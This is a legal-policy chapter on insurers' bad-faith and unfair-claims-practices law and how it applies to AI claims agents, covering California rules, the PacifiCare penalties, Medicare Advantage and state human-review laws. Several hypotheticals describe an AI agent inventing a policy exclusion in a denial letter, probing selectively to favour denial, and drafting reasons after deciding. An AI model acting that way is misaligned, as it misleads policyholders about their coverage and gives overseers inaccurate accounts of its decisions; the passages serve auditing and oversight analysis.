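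States disagree about whether insurers should simply minimise the expected loss. If the chance of losing at trial were 30%, an insurer whose policy had no limit would refuse the $100,000 offer, but the woman would still have a 30% chance of owing $200,000. The New Hampshire Supreme Court objected in 1971 that a risk can be minimal for a company with thousands of claims and catastrophic for one person. Courts in Arizona and Iowa have also required insurers to weigh that difference. New York is easier on insurers, because a policyholder there must show that the insurer lost an actual chance to settle when no serious doubt about her liability remained. An insurer with a 60% chance of winning at trial could probably refuse the offer safely in New York. A claims agent that works in several states would therefore need a different rule for some of them.

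The objective also caps what the insurer must pay to settle at its policy limit. If the man asked for $110,000, settling would still cost the insurer and the woman less in total than a trial. The insurer can satisfy section 24 by offering its $100,000 and telling the woman about the demand, so she can decide whether to add the other $10,000. An agent that automatically rejected the demand for exceeding the limit would deprive her of that choice.

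### Looking for facts on both sides

Minimizing the joint loss doesn't help decide how much to pay on a first-party claim. The policyholder receives whatever the insurer pays, so their joint loss is the same whether the insurer pays her $2,000 or $8,000. California's courts require equal consideration in first-party claims too, and in *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha Ins. Co.* (1979) the state's Supreme Court applied that requirement to the insurer's investigation.

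Michael Egan's disability policy paid $200 a month for life if an accident disabled him completely. It paid for three months at most if he had an illness that did not confine him to his home. He hurt his back at work in 1970 and had surgery the next year. An adjuster found a letter in workers' compensation records from Egan's surgeon, describing probable disc disease "finally culminating in a specific incident". Another doctor attributed half of Egan's complaints to the work injury and half to existing arthritis. The adjuster reclassified the injury as an illness and offered Egan a final check. The adjuster had not contacted either doctor, although adjusters ordinarily did so.

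The court held that the insurer had breached its duty by failing to investigate properly. To give Egan's interests equal consideration, the insurer had to "fully inquire into possible bases that might support the insured's claim". The court upheld $123,600 in compensatory damages but reversed a $5 million punitive award as excessive. Justice Clark would have allowed no punitive damages. He thought the doctors' letters supported the reclassification as they stood, but he agreed that the insurer had been negligent in not inquiring further.

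A claims agent instructed to find grounds for classifying Egan's condition as an illness could stop investigating once it found the word "disease". One instructed to look for evidence on both sides would also notice "specific incident" and ask the surgeon what had caused the disability. The instruction matters even if the agent reads every document correctly. An agent that requests more records whenever the evidence favours payment, and stops as soon as the evidence favours denial, will make mostly underpayment mistakes.

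Iowa, for one, does not forbid an insurer to stop there, as *Bellville* shows. A draft of the Restatement of Torts, excerpted in a newsletter of the American College of Coverage Counsel (ACCC, 2023), also describes the settlement duty as peculiar to liability insurance, with no counterpart in its rule for first-party claims. The California court treats the settlement duty and the duty in first-party claims as aspects of the same duty. *Egan* is therefore a firm guide for an agent handling claims in California but a less certain one elsewhere. Insurers in other states still have a practical reason to follow it. JD Supra's *Form and Substance* points out that a thorough investigation lowers the risk of a bad-faith verdict even when the denial turns out to be wrong.

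### Why insurers are not full fiduciaries

Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. Courts sometimes call insurers fiduciaries too, and Colorado's highest court has called the relationship "quasi-fiduciary", but most courts do not impose the full duty. In *Vu v. Prudential Property & Casualty Ins. Co.* (2001), the California Supreme Court explained that insurers are not fiduciaries but owe special duties that resemble a fiduciary's. These duties arise from the nature of the insurance contract, in which the policyholder often has little bargaining power and must depend on the insurer's good faith.

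A trustee manages money that belongs to the beneficiary, but in a first-party claim the dispute is often over whether the policyholder is entitled to the money at all. An insurer that had to put her interests first could hardly contest a doubtful claim. The contract also limits the insurer's special duties, which do not extend to losses the insurer never agreed to cover, according to a passage the California Court of Appeal quoted in *Thompson v. Cannon* (1990). An insurer also does not have to tell a customer that it would have accepted a lower premium, according to the law firm Gordon Rees's account of *Levine v. Blue Shield of California*.

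An insurer comes closest to being a fiduciary when it defends a policyholder, because it is then acting for her against someone else. Under Section 11 of the Restatement, it therefore has no right to confidential information from the defence that it could use against her. Suppose the woman who skidded tells her defence lawyer confidentially that she was delivering food for pay, which her policy excludes. The insurer has no right to learn this from the lawyer, although it could use the same admission if she made it in a deposition. An insurer that gives one claims agent both the defence lawyer's confidential notes and the coverage file undermines this protection, and would struggle to prove that the agent ignored what it had read. It would be safer to use two agents, each with access to only one of these sources.

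### The interests of other policyholders

Equal consideration does not change what the insurer owes. Premiums pay for claims, so when an insurer pays a claim it does not owe, much of the money comes from its other customers. If an insurer covers 10,000 households and overpays each of 500 claims a year by $1,000, it has to collect an average of $50 more a year from every household. In *Egan*, Justice Clark similarly expected insurers to recover punitive damages through higher premiums.

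Underpaying each claim by $1,000 would save each of the 10,000 households $50, but the money would come from the 500 that had losses, and every household bought insurance to protect itself against such losses. The interests of other policyholders are a good reason to refuse claims that the policy does not cover, but they do not justify paying less than the policy promises.

### An unclaimed benefit and a suspected fraud

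Suppose the homeowner with the burst pipe claims for her ruined floor. Her policy also covers a hotel while the house is uninhabitable, but she does not know this and never asks. She mentions in an email to the claims agent that she is staying in a motel.

*Egan* supports telling her about the benefit but does not settle the point, because Egan had asked for the benefits in dispute. The closest California decisions concern deadlines for suing. In *Vu*, an inspector told Peter Vu that earthquake damage to his house totalled $3,962.50, well below his $30,000 deductible. The next year Vu found much more damage. The court held that the insurer could lose the protection of a one-year deadline if Vu had reasonably relied on the inspector's figure. But it also approved an earlier decision in favour of an insurer that had told a couple their policy did not cover their sinking house. The couple discovered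 seven years later that it did. However, they had known the facts about the damage all along, and the insurer had not concealed any of them.

These decisions protect policyholders more against false statements of fact than against silence about what a policy covers, although state claims regulations can also impose disclosure duties. One way to test a claims agent is to see whether it would mention an exclusion the homeowner had not thought of. If it would, equal consideration means it should mention the hotel benefit too. The agent can check the whole policy against her email in seconds, so the insurer could not easily claim that nobody noticed the benefit.

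Suppose the agent suspects her of fraud because the flooring company's repair invoice is dated a week before the leak. Equal consideration does not require the insurer to ignore this, and other policyholders would bear the cost of an invented claim. The *Egan* court acknowledged that insurers may find it hard to tell fraudulent claims from honest ones, especially in disability insurance, but still required them to investigate thoroughly before denying a claim.

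Egan's insurer had some grounds for suspicion, because he said he could not work while his doctor's form said he could have returned on September 29 and earlier records gave a date of July 1. According to trial testimony, the claims manager called him a fraud and laughed when he offered to see any doctor the insurer chose. An examination could have confirmed or removed the suspicion. In the homeowner's case, the agent should ask her about the date and check it with the flooring company. The insurer owes her for the floor if someone there mistyped the date, but it has a sound reason to refuse if the flooring company did the work before the pipe burst.

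## What unfair claims practices acts require

Courts hear bad-faith cases one claim at a time, often years after the denial. State legislatures have also listed claims practices that insurers must avoid, and regulators can enforce those lists without waiting for a lawsuit. Most of the lists follow the NAIC's Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act, a model that states adopt in whole or in part. PropertyCasualty360's *Unfair Claim Settlement Practices Act* (2025) sets out the model act's 14 forbidden practices, which began in 1972 as part of a broader model act on trade practices and became a separate act in 1990. A companion model regulation adds details and deadlines, and states write their own versions of it.

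The model act covers some companies that the duty of good faith does not. Its definition of an insurer includes adjusters and third-party administrators, which process claims for insurers under contract. The adjusting firm that the court dismissed from *Gruenberg* would fit this definition, and so would an outside firm that decides claims with its own AI agent. A company that only licenses the software fits less clearly. The act excludes workers' compensation and a few commercial lines.

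### What an auditor could check

Most of the 14 practices come down to five duties. A claims agent that logs everything it does makes parts of these duties easier to check than they were with human adjusters, but a person still has to judge what is "reasonable" or "fair."

| Duty | Check on the agent's records | What resists checking |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth about coverage | Every policy term in a message matches the policy on file | Whether an accurate quotation still misleads |
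| Answer promptly | Days between each message or document and the reply | Whether the reply was complete |
| Investigate before refusing | The agent opened everything the claimant sent before it decided | Whether the investigation was reasonable |
| Settle fairly once liability is clear | The offer matches the agent's own recorded valuation | When liability became clear, and what is fair |
| Explain a denial in writing | The letter cites a real clause and facts found in the file | Whether the stated reasons produced the decision |

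The model act forbids an insurer to knowingly misrepresent relevant facts or policy provisions. In the California Code of Regulations, *Representation of Policy Provisions and Benefits* also requires an insurer to tell a policyholder, without being asked, about every benefit, coverage and time limit that may apply to her claim. If further benefits might be payable, the insurer must tell her immediately and help her work out how much. *Egan* left open whether the agent must tell the homeowner in the motel about the hotel benefit, but in California this regulation requires it.

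Two of the 16 practices on California's own list matter more for an agent that holds conversations. The California Insurance Code's *Section 790.03* (2011) forbids insurers from directly advising a claimant not to hire a lawyer and from misleading a claimant about the deadline for suing. Suppose the homeowner asks the agent whether she needs a lawyer, and it replies that a lawyer would be a waste of money. An auditor can find that answer, which no manager wanted, by searching the transcripts for the word "lawyer".

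Deadlines are the easiest duty to check. An insurer in California has 15 days to acknowledge a claim, send the necessary forms and begin investigating, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Guide for Adjusting Property Claims in California After a Major Disaster* (2026). It has 40 days from receiving proof of the claim to accept or deny it. According to the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *Know the Regs to Use the Regs*, an insurer that needs longer must explain why in writing within those 40 days and every 30 days after that, and it must pay within 30 days of accepting a claim. Deadlines differ in other states. Alaska gives insurers 10 working days to acknowledge a claim and 15 working days to accept or deny a properly completed one, according to the NAIC's *Claims Settlement Provisions* (2024), so an agent following California's deadlines would be late there. Alabama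 requires an update every 45 days.

Software can appear to meet a deadline without doing what the rule requires. California gives an insurer 15 days to answer any message from a claimant that reasonably suggests she expects a reply. The California Code of Regulations' *Duties upon Receipt of Communications* requires a complete response based on the facts the insurer then has, so an automatic acknowledgment does not comply. The 40-day clock starts when the insurer has evidence that reasonably supports the amount of the loss, whether the policyholder sent that evidence or the insurer found it. An agent that waits for a particular form could start the clock weeks late, and its log would not show a missed deadline.

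The duty to investigate is harder to audit. The model act forbids refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation and forbids insurers to keep asking for information they do not reasonably need. If the log shows that the agent never opened the plumber's report, that would be strong evidence of a violation, but a record that it opened the report does not prove that it gave the report proper weight. To help assess this, an insurer can have experienced adjusters rework a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's answers. It can also compare how often the agent asks for more documents when the evidence favours payment and when it favours denial. A large difference would suggest that the investigations are not objective, even if each file looks reasonable by itself.

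The duty to settle fairly begins only when liability is "reasonably clear" and then requires a fair offer, and both tests call for judgment. California's regulation lists what the commissioner, the state's insurance regulator, will consider in deciding whether an offer was unreasonably low. Several of the factors concern how far the insurer considered the claimant's evidence, its own adjuster's advice or the likely verdict. A claims agent usually leaves better evidence of this than a person does. If the agent values the floor at $8,000 in its notes and opens with an offer of $5,000, the insurer's own records show the gap. An insurer could hide the gap by not having the agent write down a valuation, but then it would have little to show that the agent considered anything.

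Partial settlements are simpler to check. Claims Journal (2011) reported that thirty states forbid an insurer to delay paying under one part of a policy, where liability is reasonably clear, to gain leverage over another part. If the agent accepts the homeowner's motel bill in March but pays it only when she settles her claim for the floor in June, the dates alone are reason to ask about the delay.

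California requires an insurer that denies a claim to state every reason in writing, with the factual and legal basis for each. If the insurer relies on an exclusion, the letter must cite it and explain how it applies to the claim. A bare score of 0.91 for "slow leak" does not meet that requirement. A language model could still supply reasons after the decision, so an auditor should compare the reasons in the letter with what the agent recorded before it decided.

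All of this depends on insurers keeping the logs. The California Code of Regulations' *File and Record Documentation* requires claim files detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct events, their dates and what the insurer did. Insurers must keep the files for the current year and the four before it. The rule dates from 1992 and does not mention AI, but an examiner could hardly work out what an AI claims agent did without that day's instructions, the documents it opened and the drafts it produced. An insurer that rewrites its agent's instructions every month and discards the old ones would have trouble complying.

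### A letter that misstates an exclusion

Suppose the homeowner's policy excludes leaks lasting 14 days or more. The agent detects corrosion in one of her photographs and drafts a letter saying that her policy excludes water damage from corroded pipes, which it does not.

If an adjuster checks the draft letter against the policy and stops it, the insurer has told the claimant nothing false. But the insurer now knows that its agent can invent an exclusion, so it should search the letters it has already sent for the same sentence.

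If nobody stops the letter, she receives a false statement about her coverage and an inaccurate explanation of the denial. The agent probably also investigated the wrong question, looking for corrosion instead of asking how long the pipe had leaked. It is less clear whether the insurer has violated the act. The model act forbids only *knowing* misrepresentation. Its rule on explanations does not require knowledge, but a single violation of any kind counts only if the insurer acted flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the act, and one misreading by software hardly meets that standard.

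California is stricter because a single violation is enough if the insurer commits it knowingly. The state's regulations count constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge of facts that would have alerted a reasonable person. The insurer had the policy in its files, so the commissioner could argue that it should have known the letter was wrong. The insurer would answer that this makes every mistake a knowing one. That objection would have some merit, because California's courts also say that a knowing violation is deliberate.

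The letter could violate the act even if the insurer owed nothing. If her policy had lapsed the week before, her bad-faith suit would fail in Alabama or Iowa, but the letter's explanation would still be inaccurate.

A simple safeguard is to have ordinary software copy the exclusion word for word from the policy on file and block any letter whose quotation doesn't match. This catches invented exclusions, but not an agent that quotes the 14-day exclusion correctly and applies it to a pipe that split that morning. To catch that error, a reviewer can use California's requirement that the letter explain how the exclusion applies. The explanation has to include how long the leak lasted and how the insurer knows, and if it includes neither, the letter should not go out.

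### When an error becomes a general business practice

Under the model act, violations also count if an insurer commits them so often that they indicate a general business practice. Some states use only this test, as Delaware does in *Prohibited Unfair Claim Settlement Practices*, a regulation in the Delaware Administrative Code.

The biggest dispute over the threshold involved PacifiCare, a California health insurer that UnitedHealth bought in 2005. The regulator said PacifiCare's claims handling collapsed because of cost-cutting after the purchase. In 2014 the commissioner found 908,547 violations and imposed penalties of $173,603,750, or about $191 per violation, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Court upholds Fair Claims Settlement Practices Regulations after decade-long legal challenge* (2018). The administrative law judge who heard the evidence had recommended $11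 million, according to *Insurer Sues Department of Insurance Over Multi-Million Dollar Penalty*, by the law firm Carlton Fields.

In *PacifiCare Life and Health Insurance Company v. Dave Jones* (2018), the California Court of Appeal decided that an insurer violates the state's statute if it commits a forbidden practice knowingly, even once, or frequently, even if nobody intended it. The statute applies to "knowingly committing or performing with such frequency as to indicate a general business practice", with no comma to separate the two conditions, and PacifiCare had argued that a violation must meet both. The court noted that several of the forbidden practices are failures to act, which a company can easily commit without knowing. It also upheld the regulation on constructive knowledge, accepting the commissioner's argument that the many people who handle a claim can together commit an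 unfair practice that none of them intends. That reasoning fits an AI claims agent well, since one company may have built the model, another written its instructions and a third approved its letters.

The ruling decided only that the regulations were valid, not whether PacifiCare had committed the violations. The California Supreme Court had earlier expressed doubts about punishing single acts. The dispute was still ongoing in July 2022, when CJAC's *PacifiCare v. Lara* (2022), a letter to that court, argued that the question was important and that the court's earlier refusal to hear it implied no view of the answer.

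An AI claims agent can meet the frequency test very quickly. If one adjuster believes that corrosion means a slow leak, her mistake affects only her own files, and a regulator has to sample many adjusters' work to find out whether it is a general practice. If an insurer writes "treat corrosion as evidence of a slow leak" into its agent's instructions, the agent applies that rule to every water claim from then on. The regulator can then read the practice in the instructions instead of inferring it from a few hundred files. It would still have to show that the instruction produced violations, because a rule applied to every claim can be correct.

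Random errors are harder to classify. An agent that invents an exclusion in one letter out of 500 has no policy of doing so, and 0.2% is a low error rate for any claims department. But in a million letters it makes 2,000 such mistakes. The error-rate tolerances in examiners' handbooks would favour the insurer here, but in PacifiCare's case the California commissioner refused to treat them as the test and said that repeating the same violation shows a general business practice.

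In California, the penalty for a repeated error depends heavily on whether the error was inadvertent. Suppose an insurer's agent sends the wrong exclusion to 10,000 homeowners and saves $4,000 on each, or $40 million in total. California Insurance Code section 790.035 allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each act, or $10,000 if the act was willful, for a total of up to $50 million or $100 million. An act is willful if the insurer meant to do it, even if it didn't know the act was illegal. But the same section treats inadvertent acts in servicing a policy as a single act, and the Court of Appeal read "servicing" to include paying claims. An insurer that persuades the commissioner that its agent's error was inadvertent might therefore owe $5,000 for all 10,000 letters.

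The commissioner's position in the PacifiCare case was that insurers lose this protection if they repeat the violation after they have actual or constructive notice of it. On that reading, a good deal of money depends on the date of the first complaint that described the error. Insurers therefore also have a reason to have a person read complaints about their agent promptly, rather than leave them to the agent.

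In a state that follows the model act's penalties, the insurer has much less to fear from fines. They are capped at $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total, or $25,000 and $250,000 for flagrant violations. An insurer that sent 10,000 letters would therefore pay at most $10 per letter, or $25 if the violations were flagrant, while saving $4,000 on each. License suspension or revocation is a more serious threat, and the regulator can impose either if the insurer knew or should have known that it was violating the act.

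### Who can enforce the acts

Under the model act, a commissioner who suspects unfair practices serves the insurer with charges and gives it at least 30 days' notice of a hearing. After the hearing, the commissioner can impose the act's penalties and order the insurer to stop the practices. Much of this enforcement starts with complaints. California insurers must answer a regulator's inquiry about a claim within 21 days and include copies of any claim files the regulator requests. The California Insurance Code's *§ 790.034* (2024) also requires them to send policyholders the statutory list of unfair practices within 15 days of receiving a claim.

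Whether a policyholder can sue under the act depends on the state, and Backus and Woodrow (2021) cover the question in a 50-state guide for lawyers. In 1979 the California Supreme Court let an injured third party sue the other side's insurer over a single knowing violation. The court reversed itself nine years later in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund*, holding that the legislature had not meant to create private suits. It added that its decision did not invite insurers to commit the forbidden practices. At the time, the commissioner could only ask a court to order an insurer to stop. The legislature then gave the commissioner the power to fine insurers, and the commissioner adopted the claims regulations in 1992. A California policyholder can still sue for bad faith under *Gruenberg*, but she has to prove more than a missed deadline or an inaccurate letter.

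By contrast, Washington's Insurance Fair Conduct Act of 2007 lets policyholders sue an insurer that unreasonably denies a claim for coverage or payment, and a court can triple their actual damages. The state's Supreme Court held in *Perez-Crisantos v. State Farm* (2017) that breaking a claims regulation does not by itself give a policyholder a right to sue under the act. Policyholders can also sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act over a bad-faith investigation, according to a passage from *Coventry* that Schwarcz quotes.

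In Washington, the homeowner with the false letter can threaten to sue for three times her loss if the denial was unreasonable. In California, she can complain to the regulator about the letter for free, but the complaint is unlikely to pay for her floor directly. However, the regulator may learn more from one complaint about a claims agent than from one about an adjuster, because the agent's instructions probably produced other people's letters too.

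### How regulators apply the acts to AI

Under the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, an insurer's decisions must comply with existing laws, including the unfair claims practices acts, whatever tools it uses to make them. The bulletin creates no separate claims code for AI. It warns that AI can bring "inaccuracy, unfair discrimination, data vulnerability, and lack of transparency and explainability" (quoted in an article for policyholders by the law firm McGuireWoods). It expects insurers to keep a written program for governing their AI systems, check on vendors, and give regulators documents about both on request. About half the states had adopted the bulletin or something similar by 2025. Some states have gone further and require a person to make or review certain denials.

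According to McGuireWoods, an insurer that uses AI must still investigate claims reasonably, and one that cannot explain a decision because an opaque system made it may have trouble showing that it investigated at all. The firm also quotes a version of the model act that requires the investigation to rest on "all available information". Under that wording, an insurer whose AI agent can read a whole file in minutes would struggle to justify leaving a document unread.

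A bulletin does little unless examiners can tell what an insurer's AI systems do. In 2025 the NAIC published a draft evaluation tool, a set of questions for regulators to ask insurers about how much they use AI, how they govern it, which systems carry the most risk and what data those systems rely on. An examiner could use the answers to identify a claims agent, but they would not show whether it pays what the insurer owes. To establish that, the examiner would need the agent's instructions and a sample of its files.

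Colorado has binding rules, but they address discrimination. A 2021 statute forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or disability, and it covers claims management as well as pricing. The state's governance regulation, which requires insurers to check these systems for unfair discrimination, first applied to life insurers and was extended to private auto and health insurers in 2025. An agent that underpaid every policyholder by the same 10% could pass such a check, and Colorado would have to rely on its ordinary claims-practices law to stop it.

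## Individual assessment and meaningful human review

Unfair claims practices acts regulate how an insurer handles a claim, whether a person or software does the work. Newer rules, almost all of them for health insurance, add two duties that people often confuse. Individual assessment means basing the decision on the facts of the claimant's own case. Human review means a person makes or approves the decision.

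An insurer can satisfy either duty while breaching the other. Suppose a prediction tool forecasts from a woman's age, diagnosis and living situation that she will need 17 days in a nursing facility after breaking her hip. On day 17 she still cannot climb the stairs to her apartment. If the insurer's doctor ends coverage that day because of the forecast, a person has made the decision but nobody has assessed her case. If an AI claims agent instead reads her therapist's notes, finds the problem with the stairs and applies the terms of her plan to it, she has had an individual assessment but no human review.

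A forecast alone is hard to reconcile with a requirement for individual assessment, but a language-model agent can read the notes in a claim file. Human review is therefore the stricter requirement for these newer systems.

### The Medicare Advantage rule

Medicare is the federal health program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Private insurers offer a version called Medicare Advantage. In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued a rule that imposes both duties on these insurers. It applies to coverage from January 1, 2024, according to Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI in making coverage* (2024). Insurers must decide medical necessity based on each patient's own circumstances and may not rely on software that ignores them, as McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Releases Guidance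 on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More* explains. A physician or other suitable health professional must also review every denial based on medical necessity.

CMS clarified the rule in a memo on February 6, 2024. Insurers may use an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions, but they must make sure the algorithm complies with the rules for those decisions (Heart Rhythm Society, 2024). According to a passage quoted by the AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, an algorithm does not comply if it bases a decision on "a larger data set instead of" the patient's own history, her doctor's advice or the notes on her care.

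The words "instead of" in that passage are hard to apply, because every prediction tool learns from a larger data set and the forecast for the woman with the broken hip did use a few facts about her. One practical test is whether a relevant fact in her records could change the result. If the insurer adds the note about the stairs and the tool still ends her stay on day 17, the tool is not considering her circumstances. An insurer can test a claims agent the same way, by changing one fact in a file and running the agent again.

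CMS did much less to explain human review. Schwarcz calls the rule the most instructive failure to draw a line between real review and rubber-stamping, because it doesn't define what a review must include or how anyone would check. The memo added only that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision. Schwarcz notes that the 1.2 seconds Cigna doctors reportedly spent on each claim might technically meet that standard.

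Federal policy has since moved toward using more AI. The Trump administration did not finalize a 2024 proposal on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' AI, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). CMS is also testing AI in six states, through technology companies, for some prior authorization decisions in traditional Medicare.

### State laws for health insurance

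California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, prohibits health insurers from using AI tools to decide medical necessity, as Bloomberg Government's *Outcry Over Insurer AI Use Energizes State Bids to Crack Down* (2024) reported. Insurers may still use AI to review requests but must periodically assess and revise it for accuracy. Nebraska's LB 77 forbids basing these decisions solely on an AI algorithm and requires insurers' reviewers to disclose their use of AI to the regulator, health providers, patients and the public, according to Mondaq. Under Texas's SB 815, the insurance commissioner can inspect a reviewer's automated system at any time.

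Washington's SB 5395, in effect since June 11, 2026, is more detailed and sets out both duties separately. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Any AI the insurer uses must also consider the patient's history and circumstances, not only group data. The insurer must tell the patient the reviewer's credentials and report each year what percentage of its denials it made with the help of AI.

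Schwarcz correctly objects that none of the state statutes specifies how much time a reviewer must spend or whether she can disagree with the software without retaliation. He also says that none specifies what she must examine, but Washington's law does. Utah's law, which takes effect in 2027, requires "independent medical judgment" and forbids relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A reviewer could still glance at the file, agree with the software, and claim to have used her own judgment.

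These laws also leave out many denials. Almost all the laws concern medical necessity, so they may not cover a refusal made because the plan excludes the treatment. They also reach few employer plans, because the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, exempts plans that private employers fund themselves from most state insurance law. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of health claims, but KFF reports that no federal guidance explains what this means for AI.

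### Property bills and federal pre-emption

Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists laws from Alabama to Washington, all on health coverage. The main proposals to require human review of property and auto claim denials had not become law by late 2026.

Florida came close to requiring human review of claim denials by most insurers, including property insurers and workers' compensation carriers. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a committee analysis from February, HB 527 would have required the person deciding a claim to analyze it independently of any AI or algorithm, check the accuracy of the software's output, and conclude for herself that the policy did not require payment. The insurer would have had to record her name, the date and time of her decision, and the basis for it, including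 any information the software had given her.

The state's business lobby announced its opposition in AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026). The bill passed the House but died in the Rules Committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate (2026). By then, Florida's legislature had left AI rules to the federal government for two years. In November 2026, the new House speaker urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026).

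New Jersey's A5494 would bar insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a homeowner, auto or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. It was still a bill when *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) described it in September.

Colorado has enacted a broader but weaker law. It was signed on May 14, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists insurance among the fields it covers. After an adverse outcome, a consumer can ask for meaningful human review, which the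 company must provide if commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The law might let a homeowner have a person reconsider her claim, but it does not stop software from denying the claim first. Its effect on claims, as opposed to decisions about who can buy coverage, will depend on how Colorado applies it.

The federal government has tried to limit such laws. In 2025 congressional Republicans failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget law. That December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. By May 2026 the administration had proposed that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave alone general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. The National Health Law Program's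 *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot by itself override state AI laws. Levy's *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Congress had stalled by June while more states passed rules.

A statute that singles out AI denials would be an obvious target if Congress adopted the proposal. Ordinary bad-faith law would probably be safer because it applies to all claims handling, which is one practical reason to ask whether courts could require human review without a new statute.

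### Schwarcz's argument

Schwarcz thinks they could. He starts from the premise that insurers owe people a fair process, separately from the correct result. He relies on the psychologist Tom Tyler and later researchers, who found that people in courts, workplaces, schools and encounters with police value fair treatment even when they lose. People judge fairness by whether they had a say and whether the decision-maker treated them with respect, was neutral, and had motives that seemed trustworthy.

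Wanting a fair process does not prove that an insurance policy includes one. Schwarcz responds that people buy insurance as a promise of protection at a vulnerable moment, and insurers advertise it that way. The Washington Supreme Court similarly said in *Coventry* that policyholders pay for fair handling as well as benefits.

His next premise is that even a correct automated denial takes away that process. A claimant who uploads documents to a portal has sent information, but no person has listened to her. In his view, this implies that her loss did not deserve a person's attention. The secrecy around these systems makes it worse, because she often cannot find out whether anyone considered her claim.

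This premise is more convincing for a silent scoring tool than for a claims agent that asks the homeowner about her pipe, responds to her answers and explains its decision. Schwarcz acknowledges research in which AI helped people feel heard. He replies that someone who talks to a chatbot for support keeps control of her own life, while an insurer exercises power over her when it decides her claim. He also cites a 2025 study in which people saw court decisions as less legitimate and less fair the more AI was involved. Experience with AI agents could change those attitudes in either direction.

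He concludes that courts should treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human oversight as strong evidence of procedural bad faith. A few states might let policyholders sue even when the insurer owed nothing. Others might treat the automation as initial proof of recklessness, which the insurer would then have to rebut.

The premises support the first of these versions better than the second. An injury to dignity can occur whether or not the insurer owed the money, so it fits a rule like the one in *Coventry*. Recklessness depends on whether the insurer cared if it owed the money. If an insurer has shown in blind tests that its agent makes fewer wrong denials than its adjusters do, it has taken care over the result, however cold the process feels. The lack of a human reviewer is strong evidence of recklessness only if the insurer had no good reason to trust the software.

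### Objections and replies

Competition may not preserve human review. Economists might expect insurers that keep human reviewers to be able to charge more if customers dislike automated denials enough, but Schwarcz argues that buyers cannot see how an insurer handles claims and rarely think about it when they choose a policy. One company's denials also damage trust in insurance generally, and that company bears only part of the harm.

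Human review also costs money, and the legal risk could cost more. Courts seldom let policyholders combine ordinary bad-faith claims into a class action because each denial depends on its own facts. But claims processed by the same software raise the same questions about how it worked, what the reviewers did and what the insurer knew about the software's errors. Schwarcz accepts that premiums may rise and thinks fairer treatment can be worth it. He adds that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper coverage in return for fully automated decisions. That is weak evidence of what customers want if, as he argues against the market objection, they know little about claims handling when they buy.

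He also concedes that AI may be more accurate than people at some claims tasks, so reviewers would sometimes overrule correct decisions. He suggests that insurers could use AI to speed up full payments and leave denials and reductions to people, and that liability might encourage insurers to find better ways to combine AI and human review. Dividing the work this way limits the loss of accuracy but does not remove it, since software could also be more accurate than people at deciding which claims to deny.

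The hardest objection is that nobody has defined meaningful review. Schwarcz describes it as a quality of thought, which a court can observe only indirectly. A minimum review time encourages reviewers to wait until the time has passed. Access to the whole file does not prove that anyone read it. If reviewers reverse only 1% of denials, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be afraid to disagree with it. Written reasons prove little when a language model can draft them. Insurers facing such an uncertain standard might settle even when their process was fair.

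He replies that courts can start with extreme cases, where reviewers lack the time, information, authority or incentive to disagree, and work out the rest gradually. This approach would be enough to condemn a review lasting seconds, but it gives less guidance to an insurer whose adjusters spend ten minutes on each denial and nearly always agree with the agent.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

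Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, suggests that a reviewer will miss errors she would have caught working alone. Schwarcz points to two related effects. A reviewer's estimate shifts toward a number she has already seen, even if she tries to discount it. Agreeing is also easier than disagreeing, because a reversal usually requires her to find reasons, write them down and take responsibility.

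The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which Schwarcz cites. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23 standard deviations), but better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations).

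Within that average, combining people with AI improved results when the people were better at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making a decision, as claims review does. Human review should therefore help most where an insurer knows its tool is weak, such as on the burst pipes in old houses, and could reduce accuracy where the tool is strong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before insurers had today's claims agents, and did not specifically test the review of insurance denials.

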